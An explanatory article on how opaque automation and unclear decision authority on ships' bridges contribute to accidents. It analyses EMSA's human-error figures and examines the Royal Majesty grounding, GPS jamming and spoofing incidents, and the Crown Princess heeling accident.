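# Opacity and unclear decision authority as causes of accidents in automated ships

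## Ship automation, and who is in charge on the bridge

Ship automation is equipment that steers a ship, keeps it on a planned route, tracks nearby traffic or runs its engines without a person constantly working the controls. Nearly every large merchant ship has some, and ships move about 90 per cent of world trade, according to MarineLink's *By the Numbers* (2026). In open water, an autopilot usually holds the course while an officer keeps watch.

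Automation has made navigation more precise and the watch less laborious, but it has also been involved in groundings and collisions in which very little equipment had failed. Sometimes the crew did not know what the equipment was doing, or who or what had control of the ship. Opacity is a system's failure to show its operator what it is doing, why, or on what data. Decision authority is the right and the practical means to decide and act on a ship's controls at a given moment. Most recorded accidents in which opacity or unclear decision authority was central involved conventional automation, some of it decades old, rather than artificial intelligence.

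### The people on the bridge

The bridge is the room from which the crew navigates. The master (the captain) commands the whole ship but is not always on the bridge. The officer of the watch, often on duty for four hours at a stretch, keeps the lookout, checks the position and alters course or speed to stay clear of other ships. This officer can use the rudder or the engines without permission when safety requires it. The helmsman steers by hand when an officer orders it, repeats each order aloud before carrying it out, and has no say in where the ship goes.

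A pilot is a local expert who boards a ship to guide it through a harbour or a difficult channel. In almost all waters, the pilot's legal role is to advise the master. (The well-known exception is the Panama Canal, where the pilot takes control of the ship's movements.) In practice, the pilot gives the steering and engine orders directly, and the crew follows them unless the master steps in.

Seafarers say that whoever gives those orders "has the conn". The conn can change hands several times in an hour, usually by word of mouth. STCW, the international convention on training and watchkeeping, covers one common case. When the master walks on to the bridge, the officer of the watch remains responsible until the master specifically takes over and both of them understand that this has happened. The rule presumably exists because even experienced people sometimes get this wrong.

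The master has overriding authority on board. Section 5.2 of the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, a compulsory safety code of the International Maritime Organization (IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping), requires the company to give the master "the overriding authority and the responsibility to make decisions" on safety and pollution. *Macneil's Seamanship Examiner* reproduces the section for officers preparing for oral examinations. Under regulation 34-1 of the fifth chapter of SOLAS, the main treaty on the safety of life at sea, the master may make any decision needed to protect life or the vessel, according to The Maritime Executive's *Who's Really in Charge of the Ship?* Another SOLAS regulation, which the seafarers' site Knowledge of Sea quotes, bars the company, the charterer (the firm that hires the ship) and everyone else from constraining a decision that the master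 judges necessary for safety and security, including a decision to refuse cargo.

In its guidelines on safe management, IMO (1989) referred to the master's overriding *responsibility* and told companies to provide the support and authority that went with it. The support matters because a master may have formal authority but lack the means to use it. *Who's in Command?*, published by CHIRP, a British charity that collects confidential safety reports, includes a report about hire contracts in the short-sea trades that require ships to berth on the starboard side whatever the wind, tide or current. Ships have been damaged attempting this. A master who asks for extra tugs is interrogated about the request, and one who refuses the manoeuvre risks removal from the ship under the contract. This is a single complaint, though CHIRP adds that such conflicts between commerce and safety are not uncommon.

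All of this law developed on the assumption that the master is on board. The IMO had to revisit that assumption in the code for autonomous ships that it adopted in May 2026.

### What the equipment does

An autopilot holds a heading. The officer sets a direction, and the autopilot compares it with the compass and moves the rudder to reduce the difference. A simple autopilot has no position input. If a current pushes the ship sideways towards a shoal without changing its heading, the autopilot makes no correction.

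Track control steers a ship along a planned route. It takes the ship's position, normally from satellite navigation, measures how far the ship is from the planned line, and changes the heading to bring the ship back. It can also make the turns at waypoints, where one leg of the route meets the next. If the position or the plan is wrong, track control can steer the ship onto the wrong path.

An integrated navigation system links the ship's instruments (position receivers, compass, speed log, radar, chart, steering) so that they share data and alarms. It can compare sensor readings and choose which sensor supplies data to the other instruments. It can also follow a whole planned route by itself if track control is connected.

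ECDIS, the Electronic Chart Display and Information System, is the approved electronic replacement for paper charts. It draws the ship's position on the chart, checks a planned route against charted dangers, and sounds an alarm when the ship nears one, using depth limits and other settings that the crew enters. By itself, ECDIS only advises the crew, but when its route is connected to a track control system, that system moves the rudder to follow the route.

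An AI navigation assistant typically combines cameras, radar and AIS, the radio broadcasts in which ships give their identity, position and course. Software trained on images picks out vessels and buoys, estimates which ones the ship might hit, and alerts the officer. Some products also propose a manoeuvre that complies with the COLREGs, the international rules on which ship gives way and how. Most of these products only advise, but a few can send their course changes to the autopilot.

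Whether a machine advises or acts therefore depends on its wiring and settings as much as on its name. SOLAS requires that the crew be able to switch from automatic to manual steering immediately in dense traffic, poor visibility and other hazardous conditions, and that a responsible officer make or supervise the change.

In late 2026, AI navigation on merchant ships mostly advises a full bridge crew. The IMO's four-level scale of autonomy places crewed ships with decision support on the lowest level, and *Towards an understanding of the consequences of technology-driven decision support* (Aylward, 2022) found little research on even that level. Some systems can also steer. In 2022 the Korean firm Avikus reported that its HiNAS 2.0 system had steered the gas carrier *Prism Courage* for about half of an ocean voyage, with the crew on board, and some developers now plan to leave the bridge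 empty for part of a passage. Everyday uses are more modest. *The Human Perspective on the Future of Maritime Safety* (Saito, 2026) describes AI finding patterns in equipment performance, alarms, maintenance and how ships carry out their routes. Saito, a manager at ClassNK, a Japanese society that certifies ships, insists that responsibility for safety "does not transfer to the algorithm".

### Forms of opacity and of unclear authority

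Opacity can hide a system's state, its data or its reasoning, and each calls for a different repair.

Suppose a ferry's autopilot has an economy setting that limits the rudder angle to save fuel, and the setting is two menus deep. The officer, unaware that it is on, enters a sharp turn to avoid a yacht, and the ship turns at half the expected rate. The setting is a hidden state, which a plain indicator on the steering console would make visible.

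On a coastal tanker, the collision display loses another ship's radar echo and switches to the course that ship broadcasts over AIS, but the symbol on the screen does not change. The broadcast is wrong, so the officer reads a false course with full confidence. The crew can see what the system is doing but not which data source it is using.

AI makes one form of opacity, hidden reasoning, more pressing. An assistant might recommend a turn to port at night, with three ships in sight, without explaining why. It may have detected an unlit fishing boat or mistaken a buoy for a ship, and the officer has perhaps a minute to decide which. Better labels on the console would not help. Hidden reasoning is also a problem for the people who approve such systems. Rajabally and Wylie note in *Maritime Autonomy and Safety at Sea* that software that is opaque and keeps learning in service may be difficult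 to verify against its requirements. The remedy is generally called automation transparency, which means designing a system so that its operator can see its state, reasoning, intentions and limits.

Unclear decision authority causes its own kind of failure, in which nobody on the bridge knows who has control. For example, a pilot breaks off to answer the radio as the ship nears a bend. The master assumes the pilot will order the turn, the pilot assumes the master has temporarily taken the conn, and neither gives the order.

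The opposite problem occurs when two agents have authority at once. For example, an officer may start a turn to starboard on the autopilot while a collision-avoidance program, connected to the same autopilot, sends a turn to port. Either turn would work alone, but the ship follows whichever command arrived last, so it turns one way and then the other until it is too late for either.

The remaining failure occurs when the person responsible lacks the means to act. It is easy to miss because everyone agrees about who is in charge. For example, an officer alone on watch has a duty to slow down in fog, but cannot do so if the engine controls are set to the engine room and nobody there answers the telephone. The masters in CHIRP's report were in much the same position, except that their obstacle was a contract.

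Rajabally and Wylie expect more ambiguity of this sort as people and machines work in teams whose division of labour changes with conditions. They say it is made worse by the commercial tradition that the supplier makes sure a system is safe to operate and the user makes sure to operate it safely. When the system shares in the decisions, responsibility for them does not fall clearly on either party.

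### How people lose track of automation

The ideas researchers use to explain these failures came mostly from factories and airliners. The most basic is situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening around and within the ship, understanding it, and predicting what will happen next. Mica Endsley gave the term its standard definition in 1995. An officer can do the first without the others, for example by seeing another ship's lights but not working out that it will cross ahead.

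Lisanne Bainbridge described the central difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but people still have to do the parts that designers could not automate, including taking over when the automation fails. Meanwhile, operators get out of practice. People are also bad at watching a screen on which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge cited research that found they can do so effectively for only about half an hour, while a bridge watch can last four hours.

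An operator is out of the loop when they have watched automation for so long that they have lost track of the situation or lost the skill to act. This matters most at a takeover, when control passes from an automated system to a person, because the person needs a full picture of the situation at the time they know least about it.

Overreliance is trusting automation further than its performance warrants. In a 1997 paper, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called this misuse. They used "disuse" for ignoring or switching off a useful system, often after too many false alarms, and "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without regard to the effect on the people who remain. An officer's excessive trust in the machine is therefore an incomplete explanation for misuse, because a display that presents good and bad data with the same apparent certainty encourages it.

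Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied modes in airline cockpits in the 1990s. A mode is a setting that changes how a system responds to the same input. On a ship, turning the wheel moves the rudder in manual steering but may do nothing in automatic. Mode confusion is acting on the belief that a system is in one mode when it is in another. Sarter and Woods found that even experienced pilots could lose track of the active mode, particularly when the automation changed modes without a direct command from the crew, and they attributed this largely to weak feedback. Opacity is a property of the equipment that makes mode confusion more likely, but a tired officer can also become confused by misreading a clear console.

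Levels of automation describe how much of a task a machine does. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-step scale, from a human who does everything to a computer that decides and acts while ignoring the human. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined it in 2000 by separately rating how far a machine gathers information, analyses it, chooses an action and carries it out. Separate ratings suit a ship's bridge because its systems automate different functions. ECDIS on its own gathers and analyses a great deal of information but takes no action, while a simple autopilot acts continuously but doesn't choose what to do. A single rating for the whole bridge would obscure this difference and which decisions still belong to the officer.

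Aylward studied 65 bridge officers and 16 operators of shore-based traffic services, mostly in simulators, and found gaps between the work designers had in mind and the work users actually do. In Aylward's judgement, the shipping industry seldom puts people first when it designs technology. Treating people as the weak part of a system has a practical drawback. According to IMarEST's *Common misunderstandings about the human element*, removing a person from a system also removes some of the error checking.

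### What the human-error figure counts

Papers and sales brochures on autonomous ships often begin by claiming that human error causes about 80 per cent of accidents at sea. The figure is old and widely repeated, and *Searching for the origins of the myth* (Wróbel, 2021) investigates where it came from. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) publishes the nearest thing to a current official figure. Its *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2025* (2025) covers 26,751 casualties and incidents reported between 2015 and 2024, and puts the influence of the "human element" at 78.8 per cent. (A 2026 edition followed in October 2026.) Rajabally and Wylie cite 81.1 per cent from the 2022 edition, so the figure has changed little.

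For EMSA's count, an investigator records the casualty itself, such as a grounding, then the "accident events" that led to it, then the contributing factors behind each event, chosen from a list of 185. Human action makes up 57.7 per cent of the accident events, and failures of systems or equipment make up 25.9 per cent. To measure the human element, EMSA counts every contributing factor behind a human-action event, whatever the factor is, plus the factors behind other events that fall in the category "human behaviour". Together these make up 78.8 per cent of contributing factors.

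EMSA's human element category is broad. Of the factors behind human-action events, EMSA classes only 54.5 per cent as human behaviour. The rest are environment (27.0 per cent), rules, procedures and training (11.0 per cent), and tools and equipment (7.5 per cent). Human-action events account for 64.5 per cent of all factors, so about 29 of the 78.8 percentage points attributed to the human element come from factors that EMSA itself classes outside human behaviour. For example, inadequate equipment that leads an officer to make a wrong turn counts towards the human element.

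The category "human behaviour" covers crew teamwork, manning and maintenance, but also two groups of decisions made ashore, "Design" and "System acquisition". A confusing console layout, or a company's decision to buy that console, would most naturally fall into these two groups. This classification is defensible, since people design consoles, but a reader who takes the category's total as a measure of crew error will count designers' mistakes as the crew's.

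EMSA's executive summary presents the 78.8 per cent as a share of investigated casualties, but the chapter it draws on calculates it as a share of contributing factors. IIMS's *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2025 report published by EMSA*, a notice from a marine surveyors' institute, repeats the summary's version. If an accident has ten contributing factors and one is human, only a tenth of its factors count as human, but the whole accident counts as a casualty with human involvement. The share of casualties with some human involvement could therefore well be higher than 78.8 per cent, though that would still not show that the crew was the cause.

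The same accidents look different when they are classified by what happened to the ship. In EMSA's data, the most frequent event involving ships is loss of propulsion power, at 22.0 per cent, just ahead of collision at 20.5 per cent. MarineLink reports a separate worldwide count by the insurer Allianz, in which machinery damage or failure accounts for 53 per cent of 2,818 incidents in 2025. Both figures are compatible with the human-error figure, because an engine can fail after poor maintenance, but they show how much the results depend on the way accidents are classified.

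Casualty databases do not record the accidents that people prevented. Saito observes that people keep many abnormal situations from becoming accidents. Even if human error causes 80 per cent of accidents, then, removing people would not necessarily prevent 80 per cent of them. Software also introduces human error, as Rajabally and Wylie point out, and this can happen at any stage from the writing of requirements onwards.

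A more careful way to use accident records is to ask which failures occur together. In *Human Machine Interaction Failure Modes in Maritime Grounding Accidents*, Kaci and Sharma (2026) studied 30 groundings, mainly from reports by the United Kingdom's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, all from 2012 onwards, when ECDIS was becoming compulsory in stages. They broke the reports into 569 decision points, moments when someone's action or omission changed the ship's margin of safety, and marked each with yes-or-no codes for communication, decision-making, use of information and human factors. They then used principal component analysis to look for a few underlying axes along which many of these codes varied together.

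The first axis accounted for 40.0 per cent of the variation and the second for 22.8, a total of 62.8 per cent. Kaci and Sharma's figures imply eleven variables, so each axis would have accounted for about 9 per cent if the codes were unrelated. They call one pattern passive navigation, which combines a single person on watch, omitted decisions, unused information and over-reliance on automation. The other, overloaded navigation, combines too many tasks with late corrections, poor communication and juniors who hesitate to challenge a senior. Passive navigation is close to what one would expect from Bainbridge's argument on a quiet night with a reliable autopilot.

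The study says its analysis has proven that groundings are not random events, but it covers 30 chosen accidents and no safe voyages, so it cannot show how often a lone, passive officer arrives without trouble. Part of the split between the axes may also come from the coding, because the axes differ mainly in two labels, one for omitted actions and one for delayed actions. More important for questions of opacity, none of the four groups of codes describes the design of the equipment. An officer who believed a display that gave no sign of its own failure is coded as over-reliant. Finding out what the display showed requires going back to the investigation of that accident.

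## Royal Majesty, 1995: a position display that hid the loss of satellite signal

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the next evening it ran aground on Rose and Crown Shoal, about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. Its bridge displays showed it in a shipping lane 17 miles away. No one was killed or injured. Five tugs pulled the ship free almost a day later, and the accident cost about $7 million in repairs and lost revenue.

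The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found little in the weather or the machinery to explain the grounding. The night was clear, the sea was calm, and all the navigation equipment worked except for one cable connection (*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*, 1997).

### A receiver that changed its method

The ship had an integrated bridge system, the NACOS 25, from the German manufacturer STN Atlas. Its autopilot followed a planned track using positions from a Raytheon GPS receiver. The receiver's antenna stood on the bridge roof, and its cable ran exposed across the roof, where someone could trip over it. Within about an hour of departure, the cable separated from the antenna. The NTSB could not establish why. *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) speculates that a crew member lowering the flags may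 have stumbled over it.

The timing comes from the bell log, an automatic recorder at the back of the bridge that took its course and speed from the GPS receiver. The signal first dropped out at 12:52, came back briefly at 13:09 and disappeared for good by 13:11. From then until the ship reached Boston, the bell log alternately recorded courses of 197° and 000°, while the ship was steering about 336°.

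Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one and the distance and direction travelled since. It took the speed from the ship's log and the direction from the gyrocompass. Neither input accounted for wind or current pushing the ship sideways. Raytheon had designed the receiver in the 1980s, when the satellite system was still incomplete and such a fallback was useful.

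The receiver signalled the change with a series of chirps, like those of a wristwatch alarm, lasting one second in all. It also displayed the letters "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (no valid satellite solution) on a screen about 9 centimetres across. The letters were about one-sixth the size of the position figures, as Lützhöft and Dekker note, and the figures looked the same as before. The receiver also closed a switch meant for a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The receiver was at the chart table, behind a curtain at the back of the bridge, while the officer of the watch normally sat at the forward console.

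The receiver also changed a status marker in its messages to the autopilot from "valid" to "invalid", but the NACOS software did not read the marker. It identified the source of a position by a two-letter code, which was "GP" for GPS. The industry's data standard had no mode code for dead reckoning in this type of receiver, so Raytheon kept "GP" and relied on the marker. STN Atlas assumed that a device using "GP" would send only satellite positions, and that a failed receiver would send blank fields or a frozen position. The dead-reckoned positions were neither blank nor frozen, so the autopilot steered by them.

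Lützhöft and Dekker simplify when they describe these positions as labelled valid. The data contained a warning, and the NTSB concluded that STN Atlas should have programmed its system to recognise it.

### How half a knot became 17 miles

The final loss of signal came 33.2 hours before the grounding. An error of 17 miles over that time gives an average drift of

17 ÷ 33.2 = 0.51 knots.

The wind blew from the east-northeast at about 16 knots for most of the voyage. The NTSB estimated that such a wind could create a surface current of 0.32 knots, which over 33.2 hours accounts for 10.6 miles of the ship's drift. The wind pushing directly on the ship's high sides probably caused much of the remaining drift, though the investigators did not estimate how much.

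The direction of the drift made it harder to notice. The ship was heading 336° and drifting towards about 248°, almost at right angles to its heading, so the drift hardly changed its progress along the route. At 19 knots, a sideways drift of half a knot changes a ship's direction of travel by only about one and a half degrees.

The table applies the average drift to the whole voyage. The real rate must have varied with the wind.

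| Time | Hours since final signal loss | Calculated error | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June, 13:24 | 0.2 | 200 metres | The error reaches the autopilot's alarm limit |
| 9 June, 15:09 | 2.0 | 1 mile | The error exceeds the usual gap between the ship's two radio position systems near Bermuda |
| 10 June, 19:20 | 30.1 | 15.4 miles | The ship passes a buoy that the chief officer misidentifies |
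| 10 June, 20:42 | 31.5 | 16.1 miles | A fishing boat radios a cruise ship |
| 10 June, 22:25 | 33.2 | 17 miles | The ship runs aground |

The fishing boat's call allows a rough check on the calculation. Lützhöft and Dekker put the ship 16.5 miles from its supposed position at that time, close to the table's 16.1. Comparing the ship's supposed position with an accurate, independent one could therefore have revealed the problem on the first afternoon, more than a day before the grounding.

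### Why the checks agreed

The officers relied on a NACOS alarm that was supposed to sound if the system's own dead-reckoned position differed from the GPS receiver's position by more than 200 metres. This was a reasonable test while the receiver had a satellite signal. Once the cable failed, the system was comparing two dead-reckoned positions based on the same compass and speed log. Both positions drifted by the same amount, so the difference between them stayed at zero however large the error became.

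A second alarm, for straying from the planned track, used the same false position and did not sound either. The officers also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so when the master compared the chart with the radar map, both contained the same error.

The ship also had a Loran-C receiver near the GPS. Loran-C was an independent navigation system that used radio stations on land. The NACOS could accept a position from either source but could not compare the two. The chief officer testified that he compared them himself at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. His account is hard to believe, because the drift was about 14 miles by then and the Loran-C showed the correct position when the master had it checked after the grounding. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking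 the two systems.

Lützhöft and Dekker reply that it is difficult to judge an error from two sets of coordinates without plotting them. That is a fair point about a small discrepancy, but an error of 14 miles in that direction, at that latitude, changes the longitude by about 17 minutes of arc. An officer who read both screens carefully should have noticed the difference.

The depth sounder was also independent. Its alarm was normally set to sound at 3 metres of water under the keel, but someone had left it at zero, the setting for harbour. At the usual setting, it might have warned the crew up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

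The crew's check by buoy failed through bad luck as well as poor practice. The master asked the chief officer three times whether he had seen the BA buoy, which marked the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. At about 18:45 the chief officer found a radar echo where the map showed BA, and at 19:20 the ship passed it. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy. The echo probably came from another buoy, AR, which marks a wreck 15 miles from BA on a bearing of 248°. The ship had drifted about 15 miles in almost the same direction, so AR appeared on the screen where BA should have been. The chief officer reported that the ship had passed BA, but did not tell the master or the next officer that he had identified it only by radar.

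The second officer took over the watch at 20:00. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket and were not normally visible from the traffic lanes. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing more. The fishing boat's call gave a position but conveyed no urgency, and the investigators thought it reasonable that he did not respond. He never saw the next buoy, BB, but told the master twice that he had, later explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Shortly after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water ahead. The ship veered unexpectedly at about 22:20, and the master reached the bridge too late to turn it away from the shoal.

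### Overreliance or poor design?

The NTSB listed the watch officers' overreliance on automation first in its statement of probable cause. It also listed the company's failure to train its officers, deficiencies in the design and procedures of the bridge system, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. Elsewhere, the investigators concluded that the ship probably would not have grounded if the automation had suited its users.

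Lützhöft and Dekker still find the report contradictory, because the investigators cited research showing that people monitor reliable automation poorly, then faulted the officers for doing so. They instead ask why each action made sense at the time. They start from "local rationality", the idea that people do what is reasonable given their knowledge, goals and limited attention.

Lützhöft and Dekker's main distinction is between available data and observable data. The letters "DR" were available for the whole voyage. But an officer who went to the chart table wanted a latitude and longitude, found them in their usual place and wrote them down. The letters would have been observable only if the display had helped him notice something he was not looking for.

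The crew's earlier experience made them less likely to notice the failure. In previous months, the ship's superstructure had sometimes blocked the satellite signals. The radar map would then jump about, which the crew called "chopping", the position alarm would sound, and "DR" would appear for a few minutes. The company largely fixed the problem by moving the antenna in February 1995. By then the officers had learned that bad GPS data made the map jump, but when the cable failed, the map moved smoothly.

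This account explains most of the voyage better than overreliance does. Three officers stood nine watches between the departure and the grounding, and they said they took hourly positions from the same small screen. Neither they nor the master noticed the letters. The fact that everyone missed them suggests a problem with the equipment and the training they shared, rather than one officer's carelessness. All of them were on their first ship with an integrated bridge, and none had taken a formal course on it.

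Lützhöft and Dekker suggest, less convincingly, that the noise and activity of departure drowned out the receiver's chirps. According to the bell log, the final loss of signal came about 40 minutes after the harbour pilot had left, when the ship had settled on its ocean course. The receiver should have chirped again then. The sound lasted one second and came from behind a curtain, which is enough to explain why the crew missed it, even if the bridge was quiet.

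The last two hours are harder to attribute to the system's design. Lützhöft and Dekker propose that, to the second officer, reporting the BB buoy may have meant reporting that the ship had passed the buoy's position. He may have thought of it that way, but the master had asked whether he had *seen* the buoy, because a sighting would not depend on the display. By answering falsely that he had, the second officer took away the master's best chance to discover the error. Explanations based on local rationality can make almost any decision look reasonable once its context is known, so they need an outside standard of good watchkeeping. In this case, the company's written procedures provided one by requiring officers to call the master if they failed to sight a navigation mark when expected.

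Treating the accident as a design failure is more useful for preventing the next one. A more careful second officer might have prevented this accident, but a connected alarm would have alerted any crew soon after the ship left Bermuda. The NTSB recommended alarms that sound until someone silences them, automatic comparison of independent position receivers, and a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers examine how each component could fail and how that would affect the rest of the system.

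If a display only announces that the system is in dead-reckoning mode, the officer still has to work out what this means for the ship. Lützhöft and Dekker therefore call for displays that highlight changes and help the crew anticipate what comes next. For example, a display could show the ship inside a circle of possible positions that widens with every hour without a satellite fix.

### Jamming and spoofing since 2025

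Deliberate interference can also cause a satellite receiver to lose its signal or calculate a wrong position. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with radio noise, while spoofing replaces them with counterfeit ones. A jammed receiver can report the loss of signal, but a spoofed one may appear to be working normally.

An aviation case shows why losing a signal can be preferable to receiving a false one. A medical plane crashed in New Mexico in May 2026, killing four people. Funk (2026), in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, reports federal investigators' preliminary finding that military jamming had disrupted the plane's GPS, though the pilots had been warned to expect this. The finding does not establish what caused the crash. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* explains that the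 US Army tests spoofing in the area and surrounds it with jammers to keep the counterfeit signals from misleading civilian aircraft. Todd Humphreys of the laboratory thinks the plane probably encountered this protective jamming.

At sea, the best-known recent case is the container ship *MSC Antonia*, which ran aground near Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, on 10 May 2025. The public explanations come mainly from companies that sell ship-tracking data and analysis. *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (Schuler, 2025) reported that one such company, Windward, considered spoofing the likely cause. Two days later, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reported a firmer conclusion from another, Pole Star Global. Pole Star called the interference jamming but described fake signals, which would make it spoofing.

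There is good evidence of interference. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) describes large jumps in the ship's AIS track before the grounding, including a position about 80 kilometres inland. India Seatrade News reports that, the day before the grounding, UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), which collects security reports from merchant ships, had announced several corroborating reports of GPS interference in the Red Sea.

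The claim that interference caused the grounding is an inference. AIS data show the position a ship broadcasts, but not what the crew saw on the chart display, whether they believed it, or how they were using the radar. An officer would surely notice a displayed position 80 kilometres inland. The crew may have lost their satellite position and then made a mistake with a backup method, or a smaller, more plausible error may have misled them near the shoal, and the tracking data cannot show which happened. MSC, the ship's operator, had not publicly confirmed spoofing when Inside GNSS published *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*.

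The evidence is weaker still for the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn*, which collided and caught fire off the United Arab Emirates on 17 June 2025. Iran and Israel were exchanging missiles at the time, and UKMTO had warned of increasing electronic interference in the area a day earlier (Argus Media). But the Emirati energy ministry's preliminary finding was that one of the ships had made a navigational misjudgement (Aletihad, 2025), and the ministry drew no link with interference (Baird Maritime, *Navigational error caused tanker collision near Hormuz, UAE says*). *Front Eagle*'s owner also called the collision a navigational incident unrelated to the conflict (DW).

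None of these statements rules out interference, since a false display can cause an officer to misjudge a situation. But interference in the area is not evidence that it affected either bridge. Officers can also judge the risk of collision by radar and by eye, without a satellite position.

The interference continued. UKMTO (2025) received direct reports of GPS disruption in the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz in late August and early September. Its bulletin for early October recorded a new concentration of AIS anomalies around an Iranian port, but few direct reports from ships. These bulletins show where position data was going wrong, but provide little evidence of how often crews were misled.

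### What a modern bridge can detect

Equipment is now better at reporting the kind of failure that happened on the *Royal Majesty*. STN Atlas updated its software after the accident and took steps to keep receivers with a dead-reckoning mode out of its systems. Later versions of the data standard include a code for dead-reckoned positions. The IMO's 2007 performance standards for integrated navigation systems call for automatic checks that compare at least two independent sensors, where the ship has them. A modern system should therefore make a broken antenna cable obvious, but as in 1995, this depends on proper installation.

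Spoofing is harder to detect. Two separate GPS receivers on one ship can accept the same counterfeit signal and agree on the same wrong position. Inside GNSS warns that crews who rely on ECDIS may misjudge where they are without any immediately visible error. Software or an officer can catch a large jump in position fairly easily, but a false position that drifted from the true one at half a knot, as the *Royal Majesty*'s did, would pass any test that looked only for sudden changes.

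To catch a wrong position on the display, the crew or the system needs a source that does not depend on satellites, such as a radar range to a charted headland or a depth sounding. Loran-C was another such source until the US Coast Guard shut down its stations in 2010.

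## Crown Princess, 2006: a harmful takeover from automatic steering

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* did not intervene because their displays looked normal. Eleven years later, an officer on the cruise ship *Crown Princess* saw an alarming reading, switched off the automatic steering and took the wheel. Within a minute the ship had heeled (leaned) 24 degrees to starboard (right).

The accident happened on 18 July 2006, about 10 nautical miles east of Port Canaveral, Florida, in mild weather. The ship had entered service a month earlier and had 4,545 people on board. It was travelling at 20 knots, close to its top speed, with about 8 metres of water under the keel. When the ship heeled, people and furniture slid across the decks, and water and swimmers spilled out of the pools. The accident injured 298 people, 14 of them seriously, but killed no one. According to the NTSB's *Heeling Accident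 on M/V Crown Princess* (2008), the steering system had no fault and performed as designed.

### How the ship steered itself

The *Crown Princess* had a NACOS 65-5, a later generation of the *Royal Majesty*'s navigation system from the same manufacturer, now named SAM Electronics. The system's autopilot, called the trackpilot, could follow a planned route (track mode), hold a direction over the ground (course mode) or hold a compass heading (heading mode). The crew used heading mode that afternoon.

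The rudder limit capped the rudder angle that the trackpilot could order, and an alarm sounded when the trackpilot reached it. According to a U.S. Coast Guard safety alert, such limits are meant to restrict the rudder to small course changes even when the sensors report a large error.

The other setting, rudder economy, ran from 1 to 10 and controlled how strictly the trackpilot held the ship's heading. Level 1 gave "precise" steering for calm seas. Higher levels were more "tolerant", allowing the heading to wander further so that the rudder did not correct for every wave. The sea was calm, but rudder economy was set to 5, which the manual reserved for "bad" conditions.

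A large ship keeps turning after its rudder returns to the centre, so an autopilot has to apply opposite rudder before the ship reaches the right heading. If this is too weak or too late, the ship swings past the heading and the autopilot has to turn it back.

Shallow water makes steering harder. Water speeds up as it passes between the hull and the seabed, its pressure falls, and the ship sinks lower, an effect called squat. Squat grows roughly with the square of the speed, and steering becomes less predictable. S. Kruger, a researcher in Hamburg who studied the problem for SAM Electronics after the accident, found that when a wide ship turns in these conditions, its heel changes the flow under the hull in a way that strengthens the turn. Stopping the turn takes more rudder, and the swings gradually grow. In his view, an autopilot designed around the ship's behaviour in deep water could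 not handle these conditions.

Kruger also worked out when to expect trouble. A ship makes waves whose length increases with the square of its speed, and shallow water begins to affect the ship when the depth is less than half that length. With depth *d* in metres and speed *v* in knots, this gives

d < 0.085v².

For a hull like that of the *Crown Princess*, he calculated that manoeuvrability changes significantly at

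d < 0.065v².

At 20 knots, the two depth thresholds are 34 and 26 metres. The water was about 17 metres deep, including the ship's 8.5-metre draught. At that depth, the ship would have had to slow to about 16 knots to leave the more serious range, and to 14 knots to avoid both. Instead, the captain was speeding up to get ahead of a developing storm.

### Twenty-three minutes of wandering

The crew engaged the trackpilot at 15:01 on a heading of 100°. Two minutes later the captain noticed the heading swinging from side to side, and at 15:05 the rudder limit alarm sounded. "We're wandering all over the place," he told the staff captain, his second in command.

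The manual listed three remedies for this alarm: raise the rudder limit, wait, or steer by hand. At 15:07 the staff captain raised the limit from 5° to 10°. He later explained that with only 5° of rudder the ship could not return to its heading within a certain time. His reasoning was sensible but incomplete, because at such a tolerant rudder economy setting the higher limit allowed larger swings. The NTSB concluded that he should have corrected the rudder economy setting, a remedy the manual did not list. The alarm sounded again within a minute. At 15:12 the staff captain asked whether the steering was all right, and the captain said no.

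The ship then began turning to port (left) in several small steps, towards a new heading of 040°. At 15:18 the captain handed the conn to the second officer, who confirmed it. This transfer of decision authority was clear, but nobody had worked out why the ship was wandering. At 15:22, as the ship neared 040° and began to swing again, the captain and staff captain left the bridge. A relief captain, on board to take over in New York, left about a minute later.

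### What the second officer could see

The trackpilot display had a rate-of-turn indicator that showed turns to port in red and turns to starboard in green. Its scale ended at 30° per minute. At about 15:23 the ship was turning to starboard at 10° per minute. It then swung back to port at nearly 20° per minute, and the second officer saw the indicator turn bright red. "My eyes were instantly drawn to it," he told investigators. The turn was slow, since a full circle at that rate would take about 18 minutes, but the reading was nearly two-thirds of the way up the scale.

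The indicator was accurate, but it did not show the second officer why the ship was turning or whether the trackpilot was about to stop the turn. This was harder to judge because the ordered course change was also to port. Less than a minute before the takeover, the fourth officer said that the ship was still turning, and the second officer replied that it was only "a few degrees at a time".

The bridge displays gave the information needed for a diagnosis, including the speed, the depth and both trackpilot settings. No alarm combined these readings to warn that the ship was going too fast for the depth. In Lützhöft and Dekker's terms, the data were available but not observable. The company's standing orders warned that squat made the rudder less effective, and a notice on the bridge listed how much deeper the ship would sit at various speeds. An officer would still have had to work out the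 consequences for the autopilot.

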